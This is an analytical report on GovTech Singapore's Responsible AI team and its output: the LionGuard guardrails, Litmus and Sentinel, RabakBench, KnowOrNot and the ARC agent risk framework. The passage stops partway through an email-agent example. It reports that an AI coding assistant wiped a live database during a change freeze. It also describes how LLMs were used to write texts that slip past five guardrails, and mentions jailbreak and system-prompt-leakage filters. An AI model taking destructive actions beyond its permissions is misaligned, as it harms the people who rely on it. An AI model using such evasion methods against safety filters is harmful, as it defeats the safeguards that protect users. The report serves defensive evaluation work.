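# GovTech Singapore's Responsible AI team: its blog, its open-source releases and their influence

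## The team, what it publishes and the terms needed to read it

The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) builds digital services for the Singapore government. It was formed in 2016, according to its 2024/2025 annual report, *Building a trusted digital future together*, and reports to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The Responsible AI team is part of GovTech's AI Practice, a department that works on artificial intelligence for the whole public sector. The team mostly studies large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to a prompt. It focuses on what happens when an agency uses an LLM in a chatbot or a staff assistant.

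According to GovTech's recruitment notice *Data Scientist, Responsible AI (AI Practice)*, staff test LLMs and AI agents (systems built on an LLM that plan and take actions through tools, such as running code or sending email). They also fine-tune models, attack them to find weaknesses, and build guardrails, which are separate filters that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. Shaun Khoo, the team's technical lead, has also been assistant head of the AI Practice since January 2026.

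Other bodies write Singapore's AI policy. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission developed the Model AI Governance Framework, which sets national standards for public and private organisations. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes the agency's role as turning those guidelines into engineering processes, playbooks and tools. For example, the framework's 2026 edition for AI agents recommends that organisations define the checkpoints at which a human must approve an agent's action, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Working out which of a given agent's actions are dangerous and writing the code that holds them back is the kind of problem the team takes on.

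The division is not absolute, because the team advises policymakers on technical matters and Khoo earlier held a dual appointment at MDDI, where he worked on AI governance for the public sector.

The team's work is much further from research on frontier models, the most capable systems of the large AI companies. The largest model it has released, a safety-tuned version of SEA-LION, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). SEA-LION is a Southeast Asian language model from the national programme AI Singapore. The team's questions are about products, such as whether a chatbot about pensions will invent a rule, or whether a filter built abroad will miss an insult in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, which mixes in Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil.

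### Where the work appears

The team publishes informally on Medium, a public blogging site, and its recruitment notice refers applicants to the blog for details of past projects. This report draws on the posts only indirectly, through the team's papers, playbook and model pages, and through press reports. For one such report, *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, in the trade outlet GovInsider, Si Ying Thian used a Medium post by Gabriel Chua, a GovTech data scientist who helped develop the guardrail LionGuard 2, and the research paper on the same model. Such overlap is common in the team's output and limits how far the sources corroborate each other, because a paper, a blog post and a news story about LionGuard 2 all rely on one set of measurements, made by the people who built it.

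TechNews, GovTech's news site, is written for general readers. Its articles explain principles and name tools but do not give test results. In *What is Responsible AI?*, the head of Responsible AI, identified only as Jessica, starts to say that following the agency's six principles guarantees responsible use, then corrects herself to "more assured".

GovTech wrote the Responsible AI Playbook for a narrower group, application developers in government who want to launch AI products and worry about the risks. It explains concepts such as fairness and interpretability, recommends tests and guardrails, and points to further reading. It refers developers to MDDI's circulars for broader governance and to guidelines from CSA, the national cybersecurity agency, for security. The source files are on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the AI Practice describes the playbook as under active development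 and accepts proposed changes from outsiders.

GovTech uses Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, to release work that developers can run. In June 2026 it had seven models, nine datasets and five demonstrations there. The account belongs to the whole AI Practice, so not everything on it comes from the Responsible AI team or concerns AI safety; one demonstration, for example, recognises plants and animals. GovTech also posts papers for researchers on arXiv, a server that hosts papers before or without peer review, and sends some of its papers to academic workshops.

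### The main releases, 2024 to 2026

Many of the releases are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items used to compare systems. Each release below has the date of its accompanying paper, if there is one. Otherwise, the date is one by which the release was already public, because GovTech shows only the latest update of each model on Hugging Face. Dataset sizes are row counts from Hugging Face.

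| Date | Release | Kind | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | LionGuard 1 | Guardrail | Flag unsafe text in Singapore English | 100 kB of files |
| November 2024 | Off-topic guardrail | Guardrail (two models) | Flag requests outside an application's purpose | 2 million synthetic examples |
| By February 2025 | SEA-LION 2.1 "secure" | Safety-tuned LLM | Give safer replies | 8 billion parameters |
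| March 2025 | MinorBench | Benchmark | Test whether models refuse requests unsuitable for children | 299 rows |
| May 2025 | KnowOrNot with PolicyBench | Testing library and benchmark | Test whether a model admits that its documents lack the answer | About 3,310 rows |
| July 2025 | RabakBench | Benchmark | Test guardrails on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil | About 5,360 rows |
| July 2025 | CIRCLE | Benchmark | Test the security of models that run code | About 1,260 rows |
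| Mid-2025 | LionGuard 2 | Guardrail | Flag unsafe text in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil | 849,000 parameters |
| By November 2025 | LionGuard 2.1 | Guardrail | Later version of LionGuard 2 | 849,000 parameters |
| By November 2025 | ARC Framework | Risk framework | Link what an agent can do to risks and controls | Not applicable |
| 2025 | RAI Bench | Public scoreboard | Compare LLMs on refusal, document-based answers and fairness | Three tests |
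| By June 2026 | RubricBench | Benchmark | Check automated judges against human ones | 108 rows |
| By June 2026 | SynthSite | Video dataset | Detect workers under suspended loads | 55 clips |
| July 2026 | Kaleidoscope | Testing workflow | Test an application against its owner's criteria | Not applicable |

LionGuard 2 has so few parameters because the count covers only the final classifier. A separate model first turns the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the classifier works on those. The 2 million examples behind the off-topic guardrail are synthetic. The team had an LLM write them because, as GovTech explains, real examples of misuse are often unavailable before a product launches. The questions in GovTech's *PolicyBench* come in four files, on the driving theory test, the Central Provident Fund (the state pension scheme), immigration, and MediShield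 health insurance. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* (RAI Bench) tests refusal by giving each model 50 hostile prompts from the earlier RabakBench.

RubricBench, described in *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026), is a set of 108 question-and-answer pairs from four chatbots, which play a driving tutor, a housing adviser, a career friend and an AI consultant. Each chatbot answered in two styles. The housing adviser was a neutral policy specialist in one version and an outspoken, prejudiced officer in the other. Two people rated every pair on 14 qualities, including empathy, verbosity and factual correctness. The team used the ratings to test how well an LLM can replace a human judge, and the paper presents the results as design experiments on a shared development set. With 20 to 30 pairs per chatbot, RubricBench is too small to serve as a benchmark for ranking models with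 any confidence.

SynthSite is a video benchmark for detecting workers under suspended loads, not a test of language models. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (Singh and Seif, 2026) describes its 55 artificial clips of construction sites. In 27 of them, labelled unsafe, a worker stays beneath a hanging load for at least a second. Real footage of the hazard is rare and hard to publish. The labels are somewhat unreliable. The two people who first reviewed each clip had an agreement of 0.308 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a third person settled the disputes.

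Kaleidoscope, the latest entry in the table, is the workflow the team needed the RubricBench ratings for. A product team describes its application and its criteria, the software generates test questions like those different users might ask, and people label a sample of the answers. LLM judges then score the rest, and the total includes only scores from judges that agree well enough with the human labels.

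GovTech and the press both call much of this work open-source, but the releases do not share one licence, so users have to check each one. GovTech's *lionguard-v1* is labelled "govtech-singapore", which is not a standard licence, and a company has to read the model's own licence file to find out whether it may modify or sell LionGuard 1. PolicyBench is labelled "openrail", a family of licences that allow reuse and modification but forbid listed harmful uses.

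### Litmus and Sentinel

Agencies can use much of this work without downloading anything, through AI Guardian, a suite of internal services run by GovTech. Its two main parts are Litmus, which tests an application before launch, and Sentinel, which filters the application's traffic afterwards.

Litmus attacks the application with hostile prompts and reports what got through, and the agency uses the report to decide which guardrails it needs, according to GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026). Developers can start the tests from a web page or build them into the automated pipeline that checks each new version of their software, according to GovTech's *Litmus* product page. The United Nations Development Programme notes in *Responsible AI* (2025) that Litmus tests both the underlying model and the application built on it, because some faults appear only in a particular service conversation.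 A model that behaves well alone can still go wrong once a developer gives it an agency's documents and instructions.

Sentinel works message by message. The application sends it a text, each guardrail that the developer has switched on returns a score, and the application can then block or change the message. An early list by GovTech has five guardrails:

- LionGuard, for unsafe language in the Singapore context
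- PromptGuard, for attempts to make a model ignore its rules
- Off-Topic, for requests outside the application's purpose
- System-Prompt-Leakage, for replies that reveal the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model, given before the user writes anything)
- Cloak, for personal data

The last two were not yet fully connected at that point. A sample result in GovTech's *quick start* shows why one filter is not enough. The text contains no offensive language and scores zero on every LionGuard category, from hateful to violent, but it scores 0.98 for an attempted jailbreak, so it is very probably an attack.

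Published accounts suggest that both services have matured quickly. In May 2025 the product pages for Litmus and GovTech's Sentinel still carried the label "proof of concept", and the quick-start guide to Sentinel's closed beta warned developers not to use it in production systems. By August UNDP was describing pilots across a range of public-sector uses. In April 2026 Thian reported in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that agencies could reach approved commercial LLMs through a central platform, PlatformAI, with Sentinel's guardrails already built in. This integration probably matters most, because developers who use a model through PlatformAI now get the guardrails by default. Khoo writes that the team's methods operate through Litmus and Sentinel "for the entire Singapore public sector", which describes who may use the services but not how many applications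 do.

Litmus looks mainly for safety and security faults, and an application can pass such tests but still give poor answers. GovTech therefore plans to add Kaleidoscope's workflow to Litmus, according to the project's web page, *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026). The evidence for the workflow is limited so far. Tan and colleagues ran a three-week pilot with eight testers on four internal applications, including a finance claims bot and a procurement bot. Five of the six who filled in the questionnaire said the workflow helped them evaluate more efficiently, but the pilot did not compare it with manual testing.

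### Precision, recall and F1

To turn a score such as 0.98 into a decision, a developer must pick a threshold above which the application acts. The usual guardrail metrics measure the errors that result from that threshold.

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. A guardrail flags 80 messages, and 60 of those really are unsafe. The other 20 are false positives, harmless texts that the guardrail wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 100:

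F1 = 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60) ≈ 66.7

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guardrail gets a high F1 only if both are high. If a guardrail flags one of 100 unsafe messages and nothing else, its precision is 100 and its recall is 1. The ordinary average of the two is about 50, but F1 is about 2.

Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the guardrail flags 150 messages, 90 of them unsafe. Precision falls to 60, recall rises to 90 and F1 rises to 72, but the guardrail now blocks 60 harmless messages instead of 20. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a tax helpline might reasonably prefer the first setting, and a service for teenagers the second.

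The same trade-off appears in the Kaleidoscope experiments, where Tan and colleagues used LLM judges to identify replies that people had rated as lacking empathy. The best set-up, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as judge, had a precision of 89.2 and a recall of 76.7, for an F1 of 82.4. Another, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and a different prompt, was almost always right when it flagged a reply (precision 97.7) but missed about four in ten of the replies lacking empathy, for an F1 of 74.4.

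Precision also depends on the share of messages that are unsafe. In the invented benchmark it is one in ten, far more than most government chatbots are likely to see. If the same guardrail, at its first setting, screened 100,000 messages of which only 100 were unsafe, it would still catch 60 of them. But it would also wrongly flag harmless messages at the same rate as before, 20 in every 900, or 2,220 in total. Precision would drop below 3%.

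## Guardrails for local language, and what they cost

Most of the team's guardrail work rests on the claim that commercial filters learn mainly from standard English, so on Singlish they are likely to miss local insults and flag harmless slang. For example, an outsider would miss the insult "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, as Foo and Khoo explain in *LionGuard* (2024).

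Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, give "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as an example of harmless slang. They write that human annotators recognise it as a common way to express frustration, while most guardrails flag it as serious self-harm. But the team had LLMs label its benchmark, and the labelling prompt includes "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as a model case of suicidal thoughts, so a guardrail that flags the phrase matches the benchmark's own definition. The same prompt counts swearing about a long queue as misconduct. The benchmark can therefore provide evidence that filters miss harmful content, but it is poorly suited to testing whether they wrongly flag harmless slang.

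LionGuard 1, from 2024, was the team's first attempt at a local filter. Foo and Khoo gathered 138,000 comments from the local forum HardwareZone and Singapore communities on Reddit, had three LLMs label them, and trained a small classifier. They report that it beat widely used moderation services by 14% at separating safe from unsafe Singlish. LionGuard 2 has since replaced it in Sentinel.

### How LionGuard 2 works

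*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) starts from six kinds of harm: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. All but insults and physical violence have two levels of severity.

The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from local forums. Another 2,098 are comments that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote as requests to a chatbot. "Your advice is garbage", for example, became a question about how to scold a colleague for his trash advice. The remaining 3,776 texts come from public English datasets.

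Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every text. The team chose them because they did best in a trial in which six people and six LLMs labelled the same 50 examples. For each person in turn, the team checked whether an LLM's labels matched those of the other five people at least as well as that person's did. The team discarded texts that the three chosen models labelled differently.

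The embeddings come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model and have 3,072 numbers each. The team keeps this model frozen and trains only the small classifier. The classifier has one output for "unsafe" overall and a separate part for each kind of harm. Where a harm has two levels, that part gives two probabilities. For hate, these are the probability that a text is at least discriminatory and the probability that it is hate speech, which can never exceed the first.

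Training the small classifier takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. In a pilot on Singlish, Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned LlamaGuard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail from Meta, which took 16 hours on a high-end graphics chip. The fine-tuned model scored slightly lower than the small classifier on the team's own test set (82.1 against 82.9) but higher on the Singlish part of RabakBench, the benchmark described below (89.8 against 85.8).

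The best evidence for the claim about language comes from an experiment that varied the training data but kept the same design. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone. Combining the two gave 81.5, only 1.2 points more than the local data alone. Some of the gap between local and public data may reflect the source of the texts as well as their language, because the team's main tests also draw on Singapore forums.

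LionGuard 2 is weakest in Tamil. It scores 66.6 on RabakBench's Tamil items, below LionGuard 1 (69.1) and Google's Model Armor (73.4). Its training set has almost no Tamil, and adding machine translations did not help. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on the Tamil items, but adding Malay and Tamil translations lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model lost the toxicity or got the context wrong.

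LionGuard 2 did worse in a test of 391 cases that native speakers wrote and labelled in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Tan and colleagues report that it judged only 40.7% of the Tamil cases correctly. Two thirds of those were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every Tamil case would have been right 67% of the time. LionGuard 2 alone is therefore not a reliable safeguard for an agency with many Tamil-speaking users.

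### How the team built RabakBench

RabakBench takes its name from a local word for "extreme". About four-fifths of its 1,341 Singlish texts come from local forums, either as posted or rewritten as requests to a chatbot. To produce the rest, the team used LLMs to attack five guardrails: LionGuard 1, OpenAI Moderation, AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety and LlamaGuard 3. One LLM wrote a Singlish text, another reviewed the guardrail's classification and suggested improvements, and the team kept the texts that the guardrail misclassified. A person then removed any that made no sense or didn't match local usage.

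The three LLMs that labelled LionGuard 2's training data also labelled these texts, this time by majority vote. Their agreement with the human consensus was 0.68 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa.

GPT-4o mini then translated everything into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, for a total of 5,364 items. Ordinary translation tends to tone down abuse, so language professionals first prepared 20 model translations per language that kept the rudeness, and the team put the most relevant ones into each prompt. Native speakers later rated samples from 1 to 5. Chinese averaged 3.83 and Malay 4.09, close to the professionals' translations, but Tamil averaged only 2.49. Each translation keeps the label of its Singlish original, so some Tamil items are probably labelled "unsafe" for abuse that the translation lost, which partly explains guardrails' low scores on Tamil.

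Chua and colleagues tested 13 guardrails but not LionGuard 2, so its row in the table below comes from its own paper. That paper reports the same two scores for Chinese and Malay but swaps them in different places, and the table uses the order that fits other guardrails' results. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical filter that flags every text.

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average F1 |
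|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| Flag everything | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

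Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are general-purpose models not built for Singapore, yet their average scores are within about two points of LionGuard 2's. That gap means little because the papers used different versions of the tests, and the Singlish score of AWS's guardrail differed by three points between versions (69.6 and 66.5). LionGuard 2 has a clear lead only in Singlish, but its classifier is far smaller.

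### What the scores leave open

The last row of the table is the main problem with these numbers. Since 76.6% of RabakBench's items are unsafe, a filter that flags everything has a precision of 76.6 and a recall of 100:

F1 = 2 × 76.6 × 100 / (76.6 + 100) ≈ 86.7

No average in the test of 13 guardrails reaches that, although LionGuard 2 beats it by about a point in Singlish and Chinese. The team had met this kind of filter before, when Foo and Khoo were choosing LLMs to label data for LionGuard 1. Meta's Llama 2 called nearly every text unsafe, and they dropped it. Its recall was 100 and its precision 73, which works out to an F1 of about 84.

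A high F1 here is therefore a poor guide to false positives. LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish. If its recall were 80, its precision would have to be 98, and it would wrongly flag about 5% of the safe texts. If its recall were 95, its precision would be 82, and it would wrongly flag about 68% of them, too many for a developer to keep using it.

Results on English benchmarks suggest that LionGuard 2 leans towards flagging text as unsafe. It scored highest on the two benchmarks that contain only unsafe prompts, where false positives are impossible. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains safe texts, it scored 70.5, below every other system except LionGuard 1. Different definitions of harm could explain part of that result.

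Another weakness is that the same three LLMs, with the same instructions, labelled both LionGuard 2's training data and the benchmark, so LionGuard 2 was scored against the labels it had learned to imitate. The native speakers' 391 cases are a fairer test because people wrote and labelled them. On those cases, LionGuard 2's lead over the next-best system in Chinese shrinks to 2.4 points, from 18 on RabakBench. It still leads by 8.3 points in Malay, but over all three languages it falls just behind Azure (72.7 against 74.2). That test did not include Singlish, the language LionGuard was built for, but LionGuard 2 scored 98.8 on the Singlish part of SGHateCheck, an earlier hate-speech benchmark made by a different process. The next-best system scored 89.6.

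The choice of test items also biases the comparison against some guardrails. Part of RabakBench consists of texts selected because they got past five named guardrails, and four of those five were then tested on it. No texts were selected for getting past Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or LionGuard 2. Only about a fifth of the items are affected, so this can explain some of the gap but not most of it.

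Low scores can also have causes other than slang. Chua and colleagues cite WildGuard's fall from 86.1 on English benchmarks to 47.3 as a sign that filters fail on local language. But WildGuard scored 78.9 in Singlish, and Malay and Tamil pulled the average down. The AWS average includes Chinese and Tamil, which the LionGuard 2 paper lists as unsupported. Scores also depend on how closely a filter's policy matches the benchmark's. Google's Perspective API averaged 28.4, but it has no category that corresponds to sexual content, self-harm or misconduct, and misconduct is the benchmark's most common label. gpt-oss-safeguard, which the team gave RabakBench's own definitions as its policy, came second. Perhaps an agency could get much of the benefit of a local filter by writing down its local rules for a capable general model.

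Chua and colleagues answer some of these objections. People checked the adversarial texts, the team chose its labelling models by comparing them with human annotators, and a majority vote limits the effect of any one model's quirks. They also concede that matching other companies' categories to their own is imprecise, that relying on LLMs at every stage can spread bias, and that they have tried the method only in Singapore. Their safeguards address the accuracy of the labels, but they do not remove the advantage of a classifier that learned from the same labellers or show developers how many harmless messages a guardrail will block. Publishing precision and recall beside each F1 score would settle much of this.

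### Keeping a chatbot on topic

The off-topic guardrail deals with a milder problem, such as a health-policy chatbot writing computer code on request. No list of banned subjects can cover this, because a request that is off-topic for one application may be the purpose of another. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes how the guardrail processes the system prompt and the user's prompt together and estimates the probability that the user's prompt falls outside the scope set by the system prompt. One model can therefore serve many applications without retraining.

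To get training data before launch, the team described the problem to GPT-4o and had it write the 2 million pairs of system and user prompts, half of them off-topic. They varied the subject, length and style, and added edge cases such as very short or multilingual prompts. They then trained two small models: a bi-encoder, which embeds the system prompt and the user's prompt separately before comparing them, and a cross-encoder, which processes both as one text.

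On 17,201 synthetic pairs outside the training data, the cross-encoder reached an F1 of 99 and the bi-encoder 97, while a simple measure of similarity between embeddings scored 59. The gain is small over what a developer could do without any guardrail, which is the fairer comparison. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to refuse off-topic requests gave 95, and asking GPT-4o mini to classify each prompt gave 97. The cross-encoder still scored 96 on pairs written by a different model, Llama 3.1, so it had not merely learned GPT-4o's style.

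Chua and colleagues also argue that the guardrail catches attacks, because a harmful request is usually off-topic for a narrow application. They paired harmful prompts from other benchmarks with random system prompts, and the bi-encoder caught 99% of those from HarmBench and 86% of those from a Singapore set. These sets contain almost nothing but harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would also score well. On JailbreakBench, which includes harmless prompts, the bi-encoder's F1 was 83, but that figure is hard to interpret because a harmless prompt paired with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too and should be flagged. The approach can also miss harmful requests that are on-topic, such as asking a pensions chatbot for help with pension fraud.

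All the published results come from synthetic prompts or other people's benchmarks. GovTech has used the guardrail internally since September 2024, but the paper Chua and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR gives no error rates from live traffic. They say that real use may differ from the synthetic data, that they worked mainly in English and on single messages, and that "off-topic" means little for a chatbot that may discuss anything.

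### What a developer has to weigh

The threshold is the easiest thing to adjust. Chua and colleagues report from internal user studies that the off-topic guardrail is typically set between 0.4 and 0.6, and they recommend trying values on real traffic. LionGuard 2's users can also choose between its overall "unsafe" output and its six categories, which sometimes disagree. On RabakBench's Singlish items, Tan and colleagues found that the overall output flagged 10% of texts that no category flagged. They call the mismatch conservative and keep the output because it improves test scores. But those tests are often full of unsafe text, and a public helpline might do better with the categories, which also give a reason for each flag.

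LionGuard 2 handles about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a single processor. The embedding takes most of the time and the classifier very little. A message of a few hundred tokens could take about a second, or twice that if the developer also checks the reply, though caching and batching help. The off-topic models take about 0.03 seconds per pair on a graphics chip, which costs more to run. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are far larger and also need such chips in practice, so matching LionGuard 2's average with them takes more computing per message.

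A developer who controls the model can instead change the model. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, did this with SEA-LION, using 25,000 examples. They first trained it on safe replies written by GPT-4o, then applied KTO, which learns from replies each marked good or bad. Refusals of unsafe Singlish prompts rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, while refusals of safe ones rose only from 0.2% to 1.0%. Toxic replies to unsafe prompts fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a cut of 83%, although the abstract claims 99%. The true figure may be lower than 8.7%, because LionGuard 1 judged which replies were toxic, and if the model refused 99.6% of the prompts, nearly all the replies judged toxic must have been refusals. The tuned model scored about 3% lower on general benchmarks. This approach adds no delay, but developers can use it only on models whose weights they can change, and they must repeat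 the training for each new model.

LionGuard 2 is cheap partly because it uses OpenAI's embedding model, which the team does not control. Anyone can download the classifier, but it is useless without OpenAI's embeddings, which are available only as a paid service. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, the team has to retrain and retest the classifier. Retraining is quick, but a replacement model may be hard to find. When Tan and colleagues swapped in BGE-M3, an open embedding model, the Singlish score fell from 88.1 to 51.9. Another open model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, beat OpenAI's on the team's own test set (87.2 against 77.0) but scored only 61.4 in Singlish. Its other three RabakBench scores are identical to those printed for a Cohere model, probably because of a copying error, so it is worth testing again.

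## Testing for hallucination and bias, and assessing the risks of agents

Guardrails can block insults and off-topic requests, but they usually miss a false answer about pension rules that is polite and relevant. Developers try to prevent such answers with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of approved documents and gives the model the closest passages along with the user's question. If the documents do not contain the answer, the model should respond "I don't know", but it often answers anyway, using information from its training or misapplying a passage about something similar.

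### Whether a chatbot admits that it doesn't know

KnowOrNot measures how often this happens. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) start with questions that the documents can answer, then remove the answer to each from the documents. The usual method is to generate questions about the documents and have people check every reply by hand.

An LLM breaks the documents into single facts and writes one question and answer from each. The software drops questions that are too similar in their keywords or embeddings, so that each remaining answer should appear in only one place. For each remaining question, it removes that question's entry from the material and then asks the chatbot's model the question. The model can still see the other entries, often about related rules, as it would in a real service.

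A second LLM judges whether the model abstained, meaning it explicitly declined to answer. If the model did answer, the judge compares the reply with the removed entry and rates it fully correct, partly correct or mostly incorrect. Two team members labelled a sample of replies by hand, and the team used their labels to refine the judge's instructions and to choose GPT-4.1 as the judge.

This scoring separates two kinds of failure, wrong answers and correct answers that the source material doesn't support. In one example, the model is asked to name the longest Apollo mission without being given the entry that names it. It replies "Apollo 17", which is correct but unsupported. An unsupported correct answer about pensions does no immediate harm, unlike a wrong one, which misleads the user straight away. But the agency cannot trace the unsupported answer to a document, and the model may keep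 giving it after the rule changes. Nobody can tell in advance which unsupported answers will be correct, so Foo and colleagues want the model to abstain whenever the material doesn't support an answer.

PolicyBench applies the method to 331 questions: 135 on immigration, 112 on the state pension scheme, 55 on the driving theory test and 29 on health insurance. The team put each question to the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in ten set-ups, giving the dataset roughly 3,310 rows. The basic system prompt asked the model to cite its sources and to say when it found nothing relevant. The conservative prompt told it to rely only on the material and otherwise abstain. A third prompt presented the material as a narrator's statement and asked for the narrator's opinion. The table below gives six of the ten set-ups, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

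| System prompt | Material supplied | Abstained | Answers at least partly correct | Mostly incorrect answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 24.0% | 75% |
| Basic | All other entries | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54% |
| Basic | Five closest entries | 40.2% | 29.8% | 42% |
| Narrator | Five closest entries | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46% |
| Conservative | All other entries | 49.2% | 25.0% | 38% |
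| Conservative | Five closest entries | 60.7% | 33.1% | 26% |

With the same five entries, the conservative system prompt raised abstention from 40% to 61%. Supplying fewer entries also helped, perhaps because a long list of neighbouring rules gives the model more to guess from. But even in the best set-up, GPT-4o gave a mostly incorrect answer to about one in four questions it should have declined.

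The model should decline every question in this test, so a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on abstention, much as a filter that flags everything does well on RabakBench. Foo and colleagues do not report how often the conservative prompt makes a model decline questions that the documents do answer, which an agency also needs to know. Their filtering also can't guarantee that the answer is gone, because two differently worded entries may imply the same rule. In that case, the model would be right to answer.

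The differences between topics are harder to interpret. GPT-4o abstained on more than 80% of the driving questions and 75% of the health insurance questions. Half of the health insurance answers it did give were at least partly correct. Foo and colleagues suggest that the model is most uncertain about questions that are either simple and general or complex and specialised, but four topics, one with only 29 questions, are weak evidence for this.

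A live chatbot has no removed entry to check its answers against, so the team also tested whether a version of Google's Gemini with web search could detect incorrect answers. When Gemini labelled an answer false, it was right 98.7% of the time, but it labelled 59% of the mostly incorrect answers factual. An agency could use such a checker to catch some errors, but could not treat the answers it passes as verified.

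All these percentages describe one model from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. The library will probably stay useful for longer, because an agency can rerun the test on its own documents whenever it changes its model or system prompt.

### Bias, and answers that depend on age

Bias here means that a system treats people worse because of attributes such as race or sex. A single biased reply may look acceptable until a tester compares it with replies about people who differ only in that attribute. RAI Bench includes a fairness test.

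*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether models adjust their replies when the user is a child. It has 299 questions that a child might ask about subjects such as sex, alcohol, slurs, self-harm and dangerous stunts, some of them based on real classroom chat logs. Many, such as how to kiss someone, would be harmless from an adult. When the system prompt said only that the model was a teaching assistant for children, GPT-4o mini refused 4.3% of the questions. It refused 97.0% when the prompt limited it to helping 12-year-olds with maths and told it not to answer anything irrelevant, so much of the gain probably came from staying on topic rather than from judging what suits a child. Adding an instruction to keep replies safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old lowered the refusal rate of all six models tested, including GPT-4o mini's, which fell to 89.3%. The lower rates are not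 necessarily worse for children, because the scoring counts a substantial reply as unsafe, even if it is careful and kind, unless it refers the child to someone better qualified. *CAREBench* (2026), a later child-safety benchmark, criticises existing tests for relying mainly on refusals and points out that many failures do not begin with explicitly prohibited content.

### How the ARC Framework finds risks

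A chatbot's worst failure is usually a bad reply, but an agent can also do damage directly. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* cites reports that Replit's coding assistant wiped a live database during a freeze on changes. The team's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework is a method for listing what could go wrong with a particular agent and choosing safeguards.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, look for risk in three places:

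- Components are the parts of a single agent: the LLM, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
- Design covers how agents work together, what each may access, and how people monitor them.
- Capabilities are the actions that the system can take by itself, such as searching the internet, making payments or running code.

A capability requires both an action and the means to carry it out. An agent that can open a terminal but lacks permission to run commands does not have the capability to execute code. The team prefers to analyse capabilities rather than tools because many search tools do much the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub can let an agent read or change code. Separate rules for every tool would also soon be out of date.

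The framework comes with a draft risk register, which lists 46 risks and 88 controls according to GovTech Singapore's *Resources* page. Each risk must arise from one of the three sources, through one of three failures: the agent errs, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks down. It must also lead to a recognised harm, such as a data breach or misinformation. The most basic controls are compulsory, those at the second level should be adopted or adapted, and those at the third are recommended for high-risk systems.

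The version of the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* that GovTech put online in mid-2025 distinguishes baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from capability-specific risks, which apply only to agents with the capability in question. The later paper keeps this distinction but splits baseline risks into those from components and those from design, and it adds access controls and monitoring to the design part. Of the 46 risks in the register, 18 are baseline (11 from components and 7 from design) and 28 are capability-specific.

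None of the 46 risks in the register is specifically about unfair decisions, although Khoo and colleagues list biased decisions among the possible harms. An earlier version mentioned discriminatory decisions as a possible result of training on biased data. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applied that version to a fact-checking agent and scored this risk too low to need controls, which is reasonable for a fact-checker. An agency whose agent shortlists job applicants would itself have to add the risk of unfair decisions to the register.

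### An example: an agent that answers email

Suppose an agency builds an agent that reads messages from the public and sends replies without approval. The agency first lists the agent's capabilities. GovTech Singapore classes sending email autonomously as official communication. Reading messages and attachments fits best under file and data management. The agency then looks up the risks for those capabilities and adds the baseline risks. The table shows five of these risks, with controls from the register.

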